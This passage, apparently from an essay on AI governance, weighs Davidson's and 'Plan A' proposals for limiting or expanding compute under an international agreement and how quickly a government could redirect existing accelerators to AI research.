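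A commenter on Forethought's essay doubts this, because some steps take time however much compute a project has. If an experiment needs a week to show its result, a million more accelerators won't produce the answer on the first day, so the one-day figure is hard to believe. But even a tenfold speed-up would shorten a year to five weeks, which is less than the six weeks the prepared rival in the timing test needed to respond to a convoy it could see.

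Davidson would instead start by pausing the construction of data centres and chip factories and letting software advance slowly. Countries could add compute later if they needed it, but nobody would willingly scrap existing data centres. A commenter who worked on Plan A favours something similar and thinks that tight limits on compute supply might gain 15 to 30 years. Plan A would instead expand compute, because guards can watch machines, while better algorithms leak to covert projects, and because plentiful compute would let developers use safer but less efficient methods. Davidson accepts that this last advantage may outweigh the danger.

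An agreement that only kept compute exposed would build up less unused potential for rapid AI progress, because both countries would already be using their best software. But they would still have enormous stocks of accelerators, many of them busy serving customers. A government could switch those to AI research in about a day without moving any hardware, and none of the six terms would forbid it.
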